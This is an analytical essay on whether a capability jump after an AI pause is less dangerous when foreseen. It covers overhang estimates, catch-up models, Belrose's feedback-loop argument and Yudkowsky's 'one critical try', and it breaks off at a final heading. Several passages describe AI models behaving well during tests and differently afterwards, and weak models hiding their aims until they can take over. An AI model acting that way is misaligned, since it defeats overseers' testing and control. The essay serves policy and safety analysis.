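# Is a capability jump after an AI pause less dangerous if it is foreseen?

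## What a post-pause jump is and what it means to foresee one

An AI pause is a halt or cap on training more capable AI systems. A company can adopt one voluntarily, a government can require one by law, or several governments can agree to one by treaty. In 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause for six months. In 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace" AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) responded with proposals. Supporters of a pause mostly want time to learn how to control stronger systems and to prepare governments and the public for them.

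One objection to a pause is that the chips and methods behind AI would keep improving while training is paused, so capability would jump when the pause ended. Scott Alexander described this objection in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, his 2023 summary of a debate among people who all thought AI dangerous. A six-month pause might slow the search for better methods very slightly, since researchers would have fewer large systems to try ideas on, but it would not slow hardware progress at all. AI would then advance "in one giant jump when the pause ended". Gradual progress lets developers find and fix faults in fairly simple systems first, but after a jump they would face a system much more powerful than any they had seen. A pause that only replaced gradual progress with a jump would therefore do harm.

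Some people who favour restraint accept part of this. The AI Futures Project, which publishes AI scenarios and policy proposals, grants that computing power left unused under an international agreement "could lead to a very fast takeoff once the agreement dissolves". Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), supports building the capacity to slow AI down, but lists a sudden release of built-up progress among the ways it could backfire. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* (September 2026) lists open questions for anyone designing a slowdown, including whether stockpiled computing capacity would end up being dangerous.

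### How a pause could lead to a jump

Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips. The total number of calculations is the model's training compute, and more of it generally yields a more capable model. A developer can increase it by buying more chips or better ones, and both have been happening fast. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found in October 2026 that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for the following month gives an example of growth in both the number and the power of chips. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of one family of AI chips rose by about 65 per cent in number but doubled in computing power, because the newer chips are more powerful.

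All of this can continue under a rule against training bigger models. Under the simplest pause that the AI Futures Project describes, companies would spend all their computing power on running existing models for customers, and when the rule lapsed they could use the same machines for training. In the economist Li Gan's formal model (*Agreements Have a Clock*, 2026), installed computing power keeps growing whatever a developer does, so a developer that stops for a while reaches each later level of capability with more computing power than it would otherwise have had.

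Better algorithms reduce the training compute that a given level of capability requires, but the rate is hard to estimate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the yearly reduction at several-fold, possibly tenfold or more, and warns that dropping some doubtful statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates of the reduction that range from threefold to sixtyfold a year.

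That progress could continue under a pause. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued past innovations and counted how many researchers could still have found under various limits on computing power. Most could still have been found, and the paper concluded that such caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But the experiments behind new methods are getting larger, and the paper acknowledges that a cap could slow progress more by 2028. Carlsmith expects a slowdown if the pause also cuts the number of people working on capabilities and the computing power they have for experiments.

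The first large training run after a pause combines all of these gains, which multiply. Suppose that a developer's computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, and that algorithms improve threefold a year, the bottom of the range above. After a one-year pause, computing power would have grown fourfold and algorithms would have improved threefold, so the new run could be equivalent to one with twelve times the computing power of the last run before the pause, slightly more than one order of magnitude (a factor of ten). If algorithms instead improved sixtyfold a year, the figure would be 240. After a two-year pause, the two figures would be 144 and 57,600. The size of the jump depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, which researchers have measured badly, so the upper figures should not be taken as forecasts.

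The longer a pause lasts, the faster the jump after it could be. Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, is a proposed deal in which the United States and China hold back AI software while computing power keeps growing. Forethought's critique, *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026), calculates that total computing power would rise about a hundredfold by 2033 and a further hundredfold by 2040. Unused algorithms would also accumulate, because companies could research new methods but would need permission to use the dangerous ones. A country that broke the deal could start using those almost immediately. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power speeds up an "intelligence explosion", a runaway burst of AI-driven AI research, about fivefold. On that estimate, Forethought reckons that an intelligence explosion would run 25 times faster if the deal collapsed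 in 2033 and roughly 600 times faster if it collapsed in 2040.

### Overhang, and how much of the missed progress comes back

What accumulates during a pause is usually called overhang, though the word has several meanings in the field. Zach Stein-Perlman, in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), defined it as the extent to which leading developers "could quickly increase their systems' capabilities", especially by scaling up training compute, if they wanted to and the rules let them. He suggested measuring it in orders of magnitude of training compute.

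An overhang is a capacity for rapid progress, and it can exist for years without a jump. Stein-Perlman argues that rapid progress later requires two conditions. The restriction has to end suddenly or developers have to evade it, and progress has to be able to catch up with where it would have been. A ceiling that rises a little each year may never produce a jump. Developers could also choose to go slowly. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion paper, Gan shows that a developer starting a year late could retrace the old schedule exactly while spending one eighth of its computing power on capability research instead of half. Competitors might not be so patient. Carlsmith warns against picturing a single pause after which the race suddenly resumes unchanged, and prefers restraints that continue to apply at each new level of development.

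Stein-Perlman sets out two deliberately simple models of whether developers catch up after a pause. In the first, there is an underlying curve of possible progress, and developers return to it once the pause is over. A two-year pause then ends with two years' worth of progress arriving at once. In the second, progress resumes at its old rate, so every later system arrives two years late and there is no jump.

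The catch-up share, *c*, is the fraction of the missed progress that developers quickly recover after a pause. It is one in the first model, zero in the second, and somewhere in between in intermediate cases. If a pause lasts *t* years, the jump is worth *ct* years of ordinary progress, and a lasting delay of (1 − *c*)*t* years remains. For example, if *c* is one half, a two-year pause ends in a jump worth one year of progress, and AI stays a year behind where it would have been without the pause.

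Stein-Perlman thinks the truth lies "somewhere in the middle" but says he does not know where. He asks how much weaker than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, a model would have been if someone had trained it in 2018 with a run of the same size. If developers learn by doing, it would probably have been a good deal weaker. A very large training run goes better when the same people did one a tenth the size the year before, and a pause prevents that practice. AI progress also speeds up further progress by bringing in revenue, investment, talent and data, and by supplying research tools. A pause would weaken these effects without stopping all of them, since a company that cannot train new models can still sell access to its old ones and use them in its own research.

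Another reason to expect partial catch-up is that the benefit of some algorithms depends on the size of the training run. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) discusses such algorithms. One might double the value of a small run but multiply the value of a very large one a thousandfold. Researchers working under a cap could overlook such an algorithm, or find it but be unable to measure its effect at full scale. Some of the missed progress would then have to wait until large runs resumed. Historical evidence on catch-up is thin, and Stein-Perlman doubted that a close parallel existed. The discussion below assumes some catch-up, because without it there would be no jump and the objection would not apply.

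### Three paths and two comparisons

Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, remarked that "this sudden jump is foreseeable" and inferred that society might hesitate to unpause. Much of the fear of sudden progress is a fear of being unprepared, and people who know that a pause will end have less reason to be unprepared than people surprised by a laboratory breakthrough.

To see how much foresight helps, we can consider three ways the same rise in capability, worth two years of ordinary progress, could arrive. In a steady climb, there is no pause and the rise is spread over two years. In a foreseen jump, capability stays flat for two years and then the whole rise comes quickly, as the people who must deal with it expected. An unforeseen jump is just as quick but breaks from the trend without warning, perhaps because a new training method works far better than anyone had guessed.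 Real pauses would be messier. For example, AI might only partly catch up afterwards, making the jump smaller than the progress missed. That is a point in favour of pausing, but it has nothing to do with foresight.

Foresight reduces the danger of a jump by the difference between the danger of an unforeseen jump and that of a foreseen one. The objection to pausing compares a foreseen jump with a steady climb in capability, because the alternative to a pause is continued progress, and it holds only if the foreseen jump is more dangerous. A defender of pausing who replies that at least everyone will see the jump coming gives a reason to think a foreseen jump is less dangerous than an unforeseen one, and the objector can agree. If, to use invented figures, the danger is 10 for the steady climb, 15 for the foreseen jump and 40 for the unforeseen jump, foresight removes 25 of the 30 points that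 suddenness added, but the world that paused is still in more danger than the one that continued.

A steady climb in capability is also foreseeable. People can extend the trend, and they gain experience with each level of capability before the next arrives. A foreseen jump therefore gives no more warning than a steady climb. It can be as safe as a steady climb, or safer, only if people use the pause well, for example by preparing tests for future models or doing the safety research that Alexander counts as the one benefit of a simple pause.

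Forethought's criticism of Plan A addresses the right issue here, since it holds that a race after the deal collapsed would be more dangerous than if the deal had never existed. But the jump after a collapse would be only partly foreseen. Everyone could know roughly how many chips were available, but nobody would know when the deal would collapse.

### Date, size and content

There are three things to know about a jump in advance, and knowing one doesn't mean knowing the others. One is the date. Stein-Perlman lists several ways a ceiling on training compute might end: it expires on a fixed day, a condition written into it is met, a government changes its mind or becomes afraid of a rival, or a court strikes it down. Only a fixed expiry day gives the date in advance. Gan describes Plan A as having a planned restart in 2040, so the date of that jump would be known beforehand, unlike the date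 of a jump that followed a breakdown in 2033.

The size of the jump is how much capability rises. Inspectors can estimate the part that comes from hardware by counting chips. The part that comes from algorithms is much less certain, and even with a good estimate of the overhang in orders of magnitude, forecasters would not know how much capability each order of magnitude will add.

The content of a jump is the abilities and behaviours it brings. Suppose that a treaty limiting training expires on 1 January of a known year, and that inspectors expect the first new model to use about a hundred times the training compute of the strongest existing one. A year ahead, the public could know the expiry date and the expected compute, but not whether the model will be able to break into a bank's computers unaided, or whether it will behave well during tests and differently afterwards.

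A new AI model's unknown properties are a danger whether capability jumps or climbs steadily, because each step of a steady climb also produces a new model. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan separates the danger of training a stronger model "whose properties nobody yet knows" from the danger of having a given model in use. In the main version of Gan's risk model, the danger from training depends on how far capability moves and not on how fast, so two years' worth of new properties add the same risk in one leap as in many small steps. Gan notes that this could fail if the danger grows more than in proportion to speed, because faster catch-up after a pause could then add risk. Gan calls this "the overhang worry".

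## The arguments: which dangers of a jump depend on surprise

Gan's overhang worry is that the speed of a jump could add danger of its own. People who share the worry may have different dangers in mind. One is surprise, where nobody has prepared defences, rules or tests because nobody expected the jump. Another is lost experience, because developers and safety researchers get fewer months with models of intermediate ability. A third is haste, where developers are under pressure to skip checks. Advance warning helps a great deal against surprise, somewhat against haste, and hardly at all against lost experience.

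### What a warning can do

If a cap on training expires on a known day, governments can pass laws and hire testers beforehand, banks can repair old software, and developers can decide what to do if a test goes badly. Before an unforeseen jump, nobody has a reason to do any of this in time. But people can only prepare for abilities they have thought of, and they can know the date and size of a jump without knowing which abilities it will bring.

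Some preparation for AI comes only from using it. In the AI Impacts article on overhang, Stein-Perlman distinguishes between halting the training of models and halting their release. Safety researchers can learn from an unreleased model if its developer shares it with them. Society, however, adapts to AI largely by using it, although alarming demonstrations can also help. Carlsmith similarly warns that overhangs could harm a civilisation that has not adapted to the progress built up during a pause. Knowing when a model will arrive does not give schools and courts experience with it, so some of the danger that seems to come from surprise actually comes from this lack of experience.

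Suppose that capability would have risen through ten levels in two years, giving researchers about ten weeks at each level. After a two-year pause, a developer might train a model at the tenth level straight away, and nobody would ever work with models at the first nine. Foreseeing the jump would not give researchers that missing experience. It might persuade people to arrange a slower rise, with a model at the third level, then one at the sixth, and tests after each. That would be a good use of foresight, but it would avoid the jump rather than make it less dangerous.

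Companies rush mainly because they have rivals. Warning can reduce this pressure, because testers who already have staff and equipment finish sooner, and a law passed during the pause can make their checks compulsory. But the rivals remain, and they also know when the pause will end. A pause may also narrow the gap between companies. In *How to think about slowing AI* (2023), Stein-Perlman points out that a ceiling on AI capabilities holds back the leading companies more than the ones behind them. A company with a year's lead can use some of that time for safety. If the others have caught up by the time the pause ends, it falls behind whenever it stops to check something.

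### Belrose's feedback loop

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who took part in the 2023 debate that Alexander summarised, opposed a pause mainly because it would deprive developers of experience. She argues that people almost never get a complex system exactly right at the first attempt. Software has bugs, cars have design flaws, and AI models misbehave. Developers make such systems safe by observing how they behave, correcting them and trying again. Safety therefore depends on keeping this feedback loop short and accurate.

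Belrose argues that a pause damages the feedback loop in two ways. During the pause, researchers can test their ideas only on existing models, which in 2023 meant GPT-4 or weaker. When the pause ends and capability jumps, they have less time to evaluate the new model's behavior, work out how to improve it and intervene. If capability rises steadily, each model is only modestly more powerful than the last, and developers can use well-tested older models to help them with the new one. After a large jump, the new model may be much more capable than its developers and all their trusted models combined, and they may be unable to correct it at all.

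Belrose adds that progress would probably be gradual if nobody interfered, because each increase in training compute brings less improvement than the last. She thinks that almost all the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong aims comes from scenarios where progress is sudden, and that even a moderately sudden rise is significantly more dangerous than a smooth one. On her view, a pause would replace a fairly safe path with a dangerous one.

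This argument does not depend on surprise. Even if everyone knows the date and rough size of the jump, researchers can study only the old models until it happens. Afterwards they face a far more capable model, with little time before the next one. Barnett's remark that the jump is foreseeable addresses the fear of being caught unawares, but not Belrose's argument.

Preparation can also shorten each testing round, in which a developer tests a model, fixes the faults found and tests again. If testers spend the pause building equipment and agreeing procedures, and this cuts a round from three months to one, the developer can complete six rounds in the first six months after the pause instead of two. These figures are invented, but they show how preparation could allow as much correction in a short period as would otherwise take longer. However, some faults appear only after people have used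 a model for months, and better equipment does not reveal them sooner.

Belrose's claim about the pause itself is easier to dispute. She expects alignment research (the work of making AI systems do what people intend) to stagnate during a pause, as she thinks it did before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020. Researchers then had nothing like a general-purpose AI to experiment on, so they turned to theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments, which in her judgement did very little good and may have spread misleading ideas. But a pause starting now would leave researchers with many general-purpose models, all far more capable than GPT-3. Carlsmith regards alignment research on real AI systems, much of it done by AI, as the main thing to do with the time gained through restraint.

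Existing models would also keep improving during a pause. Belrose herself notes that cheaper hardware makes a model more capable without new training, because people can afford to have it produce many ideas, compare them and check its own work. Researchers would therefore get some practice with increasingly capable models, and the later jump would start from a higher level of capability.

They might not find much to fix, though. Belrose found it hard to imagine GPT-4 being substantially better aligned than it already was, leaving aside users tricking it into harmful answers, which she treats as a separate problem. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic also says most current language models are pretty well aligned, but he considers the larger problem open. If the serious faults appear only in stronger models, researchers will learn less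 than they might hope from years of studying well-behaved ones, and the months lost at intermediate capability levels will matter more.

### One critical try

Belrose drew support from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants the opposite policy. Yudkowsky argues for halting the development of artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI vastly more capable than people. He has long held that the first attempt at AI powerful enough to kill everyone has to succeed, because a failure would leave nobody to try again. He restates the claim in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026): "You only get one real shot at real ASI".

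People foresaw the danger in all of Yudkowsky's examples. NASA approved the Mars Observer probe in 1984 and launched it in 1992. Its engineers had experience of earlier probes, could test this one on the ground and knew the relevant physics. The probe flew for eleven months, but NASA lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapour had leaked through a valve, collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. No test on Earth had reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity.

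France also had a long warning. It began building the Maginot Line, a chain of border forts, in 1929, eleven years before Germany attacked. French commanders left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they thought an invading army would need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through it, which would give them time to move troops there. The German army crossed the forest quickly under air cover, and France fell.

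NASA even chose its own launch date, but its engineers did not know how the machine would behave in conditions they could not reproduce. They lacked knowledge of content, which is the hardest part of a jump to foresee. AI researchers have a similar problem, because they can safely experiment only on models too weak to take over, and a model that understands this has a reason to behave well until it is stronger. Yudkowsky compares testing weak models to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they can handle a billion honestly. People who foresee a jump can prepare more thoroughly for it, but they still have only one attempt.

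A steady climb doesn't remove the need to succeed at the first critical try either. Yudkowsky stresses that a gradual process can still end in a single fatal failure, as when the German army crossed the border one battalion after another and France still had no time to rebuild its forts. That need makes both a foreseen jump and a steady climb dangerous. But in a steady climb, the strongest harmless model available for practice is only slightly weaker than the first one that could be fatal, while with a jump it may be much weaker.

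Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) defines the critical moment more precisely, as the first time AI systems could disempower humanity if they tried. This could be one system acting alone, several coordinating, or many each seizing power separately. Carlsmith points out that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in similar settings where less is at stake. The claim that AI allows no such practice is separate from the claim that there is only one try, and it needs its own defence.

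Carlsmith also says that we may not know when the critical try is happening. This gives a foreseen jump an advantage over a steady climb, in which the fatal model could be a routine release, only a little better than the last. After a pause, everyone would know that the first new model was a large jump with unknown effects, and could treat it as critical even if it turned out not to be.

However, a jump makes Carlsmith's main remedy harder. He wants the rest of the world to stay strong enough that no single AI system could overpower it, but after a jump the new system would start well ahead of everything else. Defending against a superintelligent hacker, for example, might take a superintelligent defender. Right after a jump, defenders would have only the old models unless the developer had given them early access to the new one. A law could require such access, and there would be time to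 pass it if the date of the jump were known in advance, but defenders would still have to learn to use an unfamiliar tool.

### Would the jump really cost time?

*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a 2024 post on the discussion site LessWrong, replies to the objection. It accepts for the sake of argument that researchers learn most from models close to superhuman ability, but questions whether a pause would leave them less time with such models.

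The author imagines two histories in which capability rises from 0 to 10. In one, it rises by one point in each of ten periods. In the other, it stays at 0 for nine periods and rises by ten points in the last. The gradual rise seems preferable because researchers get time with models at every level. The author finds three assumptions behind this preference.

First, the comparison assumes that models become dangerous at 10 rather than at a lower level. If they become dangerous at 2, the gradual history produces a dangerous model in the second period and stronger ones in the next eight, while the paused history stays safe until the last period. Much of the experience gained in the gradual history would then come from living with dangerous AI. For the same reason, a pause delays the danger if AI would otherwise have become dangerous before the pause ended.

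The comparison also assumes full catch-up (a catch-up share of one), but the author expects much less. During a pause, companies would invest less in chip design, chip production, research and the tools that support large training runs, and fewer people would enter the field. Much of this work has to happen in sequence, so large parts of the overhang might take nearly as long to use up after a pause as they would have without one.

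The remaining assumption is that lessons from harmless models carry over to dangerous ones. If they do not, the months with intermediate models provide no useful lessons, so losing them does no harm.

Even if all three assumptions hold, a jump takes time away from researchers only if developers use up the overhang in less time than the climb would have taken. People who put their hopes in work on near-superhuman models often expect that stage to be short anyway, perhaps a couple of years. If it would have lasted two years and using up the overhang also takes two years, researchers lose no time and have had the pause as well. If using up the overhang takes six months, they lose eighteen months. The author thinks developers are unlikely to use up any sizeable overhang that quickly.

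The strongest objections in the comments are about demand. One commenter argued that a realistic pause would cap only the largest training runs. Nvidia would still sell chips to gamers and to companies running existing models, and hobbyists would keep finding ways to make models run faster. The commenter estimated that the first training run after a three-year pause could be thousands of times larger than the last one before it. Another commenter thought such a limited pause would leave about 90 per cent of the overhang problem in place. A third doubted that a pause shorter than five years would deter people from joining the field.

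The author replied that chips had been scarce even during the boom. Manufacturers had evidently been cautious about expanding, and they would presumably be more cautious if their largest customers needed fewer chips. Commenters offered other explanations for the shortage: factories take a long time to build, and Nvidia had so little competition that it could profit from producing less.

The commenters have the better argument about hardware, and it has become stronger since, because existing models now have so many customers that companies would have reason to keep buying chips through a pause. The author's point about work that has to happen in sequence is stronger, because a cap forbids the practice that developers need for larger runs. But developers who know when the pause will end can prepare in other ways, such as building tools and planning the first run. Knowing the date may therefore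 make the jump faster, a disadvantage that defenders of foresight tend to leave out.

It also matters whether developers can go straight to a training run far larger than any before it. AI Impacts describes two extremes. In one, developers can efficiently turn money into training compute, and capability depends on compute alone. In the other, spending beyond the scale of past runs is almost worthless. Stein-Perlman again places the truth somewhere in between. Near the first extreme, developers would skip the intermediate levels of capability instead of passing through them quickly, so nobody would have even six months with intermediate models.

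### How far lessons carry over

These arguments depend on how much people can learn before the new model exists. Belrose's argument requires that lessons from one model apply to slightly more capable ones, since otherwise gradual progress would teach nothing. It also requires that those lessons apply less to much more capable models, since otherwise researchers could learn what they needed during a pause from the models they had. The argument that foresight makes a jump less dangerous requires lessons to apply even to much more capable models, because preparing during a pause means studying old models and writing tests for imagined ones.

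If, as Yudkowsky argues, the step to truly dangerous AI changes so much that experience with weaker models cannot prepare anyone for it, then the intermediate models that a jump skips would not have helped much. Someone who believes this has strong reasons to want AI stopped but little reason to fear a jump after a pause more than steady progress. The overhang objection is strongest for people who think that lessons carry over well from one model to the next but poorly across several at once.

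The discussion under Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability* was largely about this. His defenders accepted that people learn a good deal from weaker models, but said the question was whether they would learn enough. One critic replied that this was a disagreement about quantity, which the essay could not settle. The critic seems right. Yudkowsky chose a space probe and a line of forts that failed, and Carlsmith chose a moon landing that succeeded, but we can't learn from these examples how often preparation works. Another commenter thought that anyone who claims one future step will be unlike all the earlier ones should give an argument for it. Yudkowsky does give one: a model able to win has a reason to act differently from a model that is not.

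In the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Sam Marks said that each level of capability carries some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe. Marks thinks that earlier work with weaker models can change that chance substantially, depending on how long people have those models, whether they prioritize the work and do it well, and how similar the weaker models are to the stronger ones. A pause followed by a foreseen jump gives people longer with the weaker models, and a known date may encourage them to use the time well. But the jump also makes the models they study less similar to the one they are preparing for.

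That difference matters more for some kinds of preparation than for others. The preparation Marks describes includes research on controlling weaker models, making the world harder to attack, and getting useful work out of weaker AI. A repaired software flaw stays repaired whichever model comes next, and trained testers keep their skills. But knowledge of what makes one model deceive its users may not apply to a much stronger model built by new methods. Foresight therefore helps most with defences that do not depend on understanding the new model, and least with making that model trustworthy.

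### Time near the dangerous levels

Stein-Perlman's *Slowing AI* (2023) uses "crunch time" for the period shortly before developers release models that could cause a catastrophe, and argues that a month then is probably worth more than an earlier month. By that point, stronger models help with safety research, researchers have a clearer idea of what the dangerous models will look like, more people are aware of the risk, and governments are trying to act. Developers can also spend extra time and money making a particular model safe, which they can do only once it exists.

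A pause followed by partial catch-up delays powerful AI but shortens crunch time. *How to think about slowing AI* rates a short American moratorium as bad unless a strong policy follows it, because progress would be slower now and faster later, when time is more useful. Stein-Perlman rates a slowdown much higher if all the leading companies coordinate it during crunch time, since it would lengthen the most useful period.

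If people foresee a jump, they can gain some of these advantages earlier. Governments can act during a pause, and new researchers can join the field. Stein-Perlman notes that many of the differences depend on whether people realise that the end is near, and a fixed date for resuming training would help them realise it. But until developers had trained the stronger models, nobody could get help from them or start correcting their particular faults.

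In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026), felipecalerof warns that staying near the dangerous levels can also raise the risk of misuse, model theft, and dangerous abilities spreading beyond the leading developers. Staying there without doing useful work could do more harm than good. This counts against the steady climb as well as a badly timed pause, because criminals can try to get hold of the models while safety researchers are gaining experience.

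One response is to pause late. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists, among the objections to slowing down now, the idea that safety work goes best just before someone builds the risky AI. On that view, developers should get as close to dangerous AI as they can and then stop. Researchers could then study nearly dangerous models throughout the pause, so they would miss out on much less experience. But a jump from there would carry capability well past the dangerous level, whereas a jump of the same size after an earlier pause might only just reach it.

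A late pause also requires people to know where the dangerous level is. In 2023 Stein-Perlman did not think that crunch time had begun, and expected to be able to predict its start fairly well about a year ahead from the near-dangerous abilities of existing models. One commenter answered that it had already begun, and others asked what the signs would be. felipecalerof describes a continuum with no clear starting point, and expects people in a critical period to be unsure whether they are in one. A government that waited for unmistakable signs could stop too late, but if it stopped at the first hint, it could spend the pause studying models too weak for it to learn what it needed.

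## Simple models: comparing the three paths with numbers

A government deciding when to halt AI training, and for how long, would want a rough estimate of the capability jump that would follow the halt. The estimate is easy to calculate, but it depends heavily on assumptions about money and algorithms.

### How large an overhang gets

If we measure an overhang in orders of magnitude, as Stein-Perlman suggested, the estimate is a single multiplication:

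overhang = catch-up share × yearly growth × years paused

Yearly growth is also measured in orders of magnitude. Suppose training compute would have grown fourfold a year without a pause, the rate at which computing power grows in Gan's model. Fourfold growth is about 0.6 orders of magnitude, since 10 to the power of 0.6 is about 4. With full catch-up, a two-year pause leaves an overhang of 1 × 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 orders of magnitude, so the first training run after the pause can be 16 times as large as the last one before it. With a catch-up share of one half, the overhang is 0.6 and the new run is four times as large. Halving the catch-up share reduces the jump to its square root, so uncertainty about catch-up matters most when the jump would otherwise be very large.

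Fourfold annual growth is a slightly cautious assumption. Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a likely range of four to six. At fivefold growth, the training run after a two-year pause would be 25 times as large as the last one before it with full catch-up, and five times as large with half catch-up.

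Most of that growth comes from higher spending. The cost of training has risen about 3.5-fold a year, and the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has risen by 49 per cent a year, which together give growth of slightly more than fivefold a year. If companies came out of a two-year pause with the same training budgets as before, better chips alone would let them do a run only 2.2 times as large. To reach 25 times, they would have to raise their spending immediately to what it would have been by then without a pause. They would also need large enough data centres. The largest take about two years to build, so companies would have to have kept building during the pause, for example to serve customers.

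The recent rate may not last through a long pause either. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing power faster than the world as a whole. Once they hold a much larger share of the total, their growth will depend more on how fast the world makes chips. If the rate were 2.5-fold a year, which is how fast quarterly sales of computing power have recently grown, the two-year figure would fall from 25 to about six.

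The catch-up share is the least certain of the three numbers. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* found no similar cases elsewhere, so there is no record to estimate it from.

### From 16 times to 32,000 times

Published estimates of the jump vary widely. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, the 2023 essay that contains the feedback-loop argument, Belrose counts only improvements in chips. Their performance per dollar doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, it doubles four times in ten years, a 16-fold increase. A commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* estimated a 32,000-fold increase after three years.

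The commenter multiplied three gains. Nvidia's best gaming card was about four times as good at running AI models as its predecessor, and the commenter assumed three more generations with the same gain, which makes 64 times. Algorithms had improved faster than chips, so the commenter assumed they would add a further gain of at least 64 times. The commenter also expected companies to be willing to pay more for a single run, and doubling the budget every year for three years multiplies it by eight. The product of the three gains is 32,768.

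The table puts both estimates on the same three-year footing and adds one that uses recent growth rates. All of them assume full catch-up.

| Estimate | Better chips | Better algorithms | Higher spending | Total after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belrose | 2.3 | not counted | not counted | 2.3 |
| Commenter | 64 | 64 | 8 | about 32,800 |
| Recent rates | 3.3 | 27 | 43 | about 3,800 |

Over three years, the two original estimates differ by a factor of about 14,000. Algorithms and spending, which Belrose leaves out, account for a factor of 512, and different assumptions about chips account for the remaining factor of 28.

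The commenter expected too much from chips. Nvidia had released those two gaming cards about two years apart, so three more generations would take about six years. Epoch AI measured a rate of 49 per cent a year, which is faster than Belrose assumed and would give about a 50-fold gain in ten years instead of 16-fold, but is still far below fourfold a year. The commenter's estimate for spending was cautious, since training costs have been rising 3.5-fold a year. The figure of 27 for algorithms assumes a threefold improvement each year, the bottom of the published range.

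The post's author replied that the commenter had ignored how a pause would reduce demand for every input, including chip development. The author also doubted that companies would keep raising their budgets smoothly through a pause of, say, ten years. At recent rates, spending is the largest of the three factors. The total in the last row would fall from 3,800 to about 90 if budgets stayed flat, or to about 60 if budgets rose as before but developers recovered only half of the missed progress, though either would still be a very large jump.

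A pause can be lifted gradually. Belrose accepts that the size of the jump depends on how quickly this happens, but points out that even with a gradual end, the hardware available for training would improve faster than it would have without a pause. Suppose that compute normally grows fourfold a year, and that after a two-year pause the government takes two more years to return developers to the old trend. They would then fit four years of growth into two, so compute would grow 16-fold a year. If the government took eight years instead, compute would grow between fivefold and sixfold a year, which is hardly a jump. Belrose doubts that governments would follow such a careful schedule and expects a rapid or haphazard end.

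### A model of fault removal

A small calculation illustrates how far preparation can make up for the testing time that developers lose in a jump. Its numbers are invented, and it does not appear in any published study.

Suppose that a new AI model would have a certain number of serious faults if nobody did anything about them. Preparation before the model exists, using only older models, removes a share *p* of them. Each testing round then removes a share *q* of whatever is left. After *n* rounds, the share of faults remaining is

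(1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Let *q* be 0.3, so each round removes 30 per cent of the remaining faults. In the steady climb, developers complete eight rounds as capability rises, their fixes carry over from each model to the next, and they do no separate preparation. In both kinds of jump they have time for only one round, but in the foreseen jump they have already removed half the faults.

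| Path | Removed by preparation | Testing rounds | Faults left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady climb | none | 8 | 6% |
| Unforeseen jump | none | 1 | 70% |
| Foreseen jump | half | 1 | 35% |
| Foreseen jump, model held back | half | 8 | 3% |

Foresight halves the number of faults that a jump leaves, but the foreseen jump still leaves six times as many as the steady climb.

With one round of testing, the foreseen jump matches the steady climb when (1 − *p*) × 0.7 = 0.7<sup>8</sup>. Dividing both sides by 0.7 gives 1 − *p* = 0.7<sup>7</sup>, which is about 0.08, so *p* has to be about 0.92. People would have to remove about eleven of every twelve faults before seeing the model. With four rounds they would need to remove 76 per cent in advance, and with six rounds 51 per cent. Removing half the faults beforehand reduces them about as much as two testing rounds would, but a jump with one round of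 testing has seven fewer rounds than the steady climb.

The break-even point is lower if testing works badly. With *q* at 0.1, the steady climb leaves 43 per cent of the faults, and the foreseen jump matches it once preparation removes 52 per cent. Someone who thinks developers learn little from each testing round therefore has less reason to worry about losing seven rounds, and also less reason to worry about how good the preparation is.

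The foreseen jump does better than the steady climb if a testing regime can hold the model back for all eight rounds. Most of that improvement comes from the testing. Even an unforeseen jump would leave only 6 per cent of the faults if someone held the model back for eight rounds. But a government that foresees the jump has the chance to pass a law beforehand that allows the delay, while a government surprised by it might have no power to delay anything. If each round took three months, the delay would last two years, as long as the pause itself.

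The calculation leaves out several things that could change the result:

- **Faults that testing never finds.** A model might behave well whenever it recognises a test. If neither preparation nor testing can remove 20 per cent of the faults, the steady climb leaves 25 per cent and the foreseen jump with one round leaves 48 per cent. The jump is then about twice as bad instead of six times.
- **Fixes that do not carry over.** If a round on an earlier model removes only half as many of the final model's faults as a round on the final model itself, the steady climb leaves 22 per cent, and the break-even falls to 68 per cent. But preparation relies on lessons carrying over an even wider gap, so *p* would probably fall too.
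- **Harm during testing.** In a steady climb, people may already be using models whose faults developers are still finding. A model held back after a jump cannot harm customers, but its developers are testing something far more capable than anything they have handled before, and it could do damage during a test.
- **Rivals.** In Gan's model of an international agreement, a rival six months behind would at first need 12 months to catch up with a paused leader. Computing power keeps growing, and two years into the pause the rival would need only 5.7 months. With three-month rounds, a leader worried about being overtaken would have time for one full round instead of four.

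### What preparation might be worth

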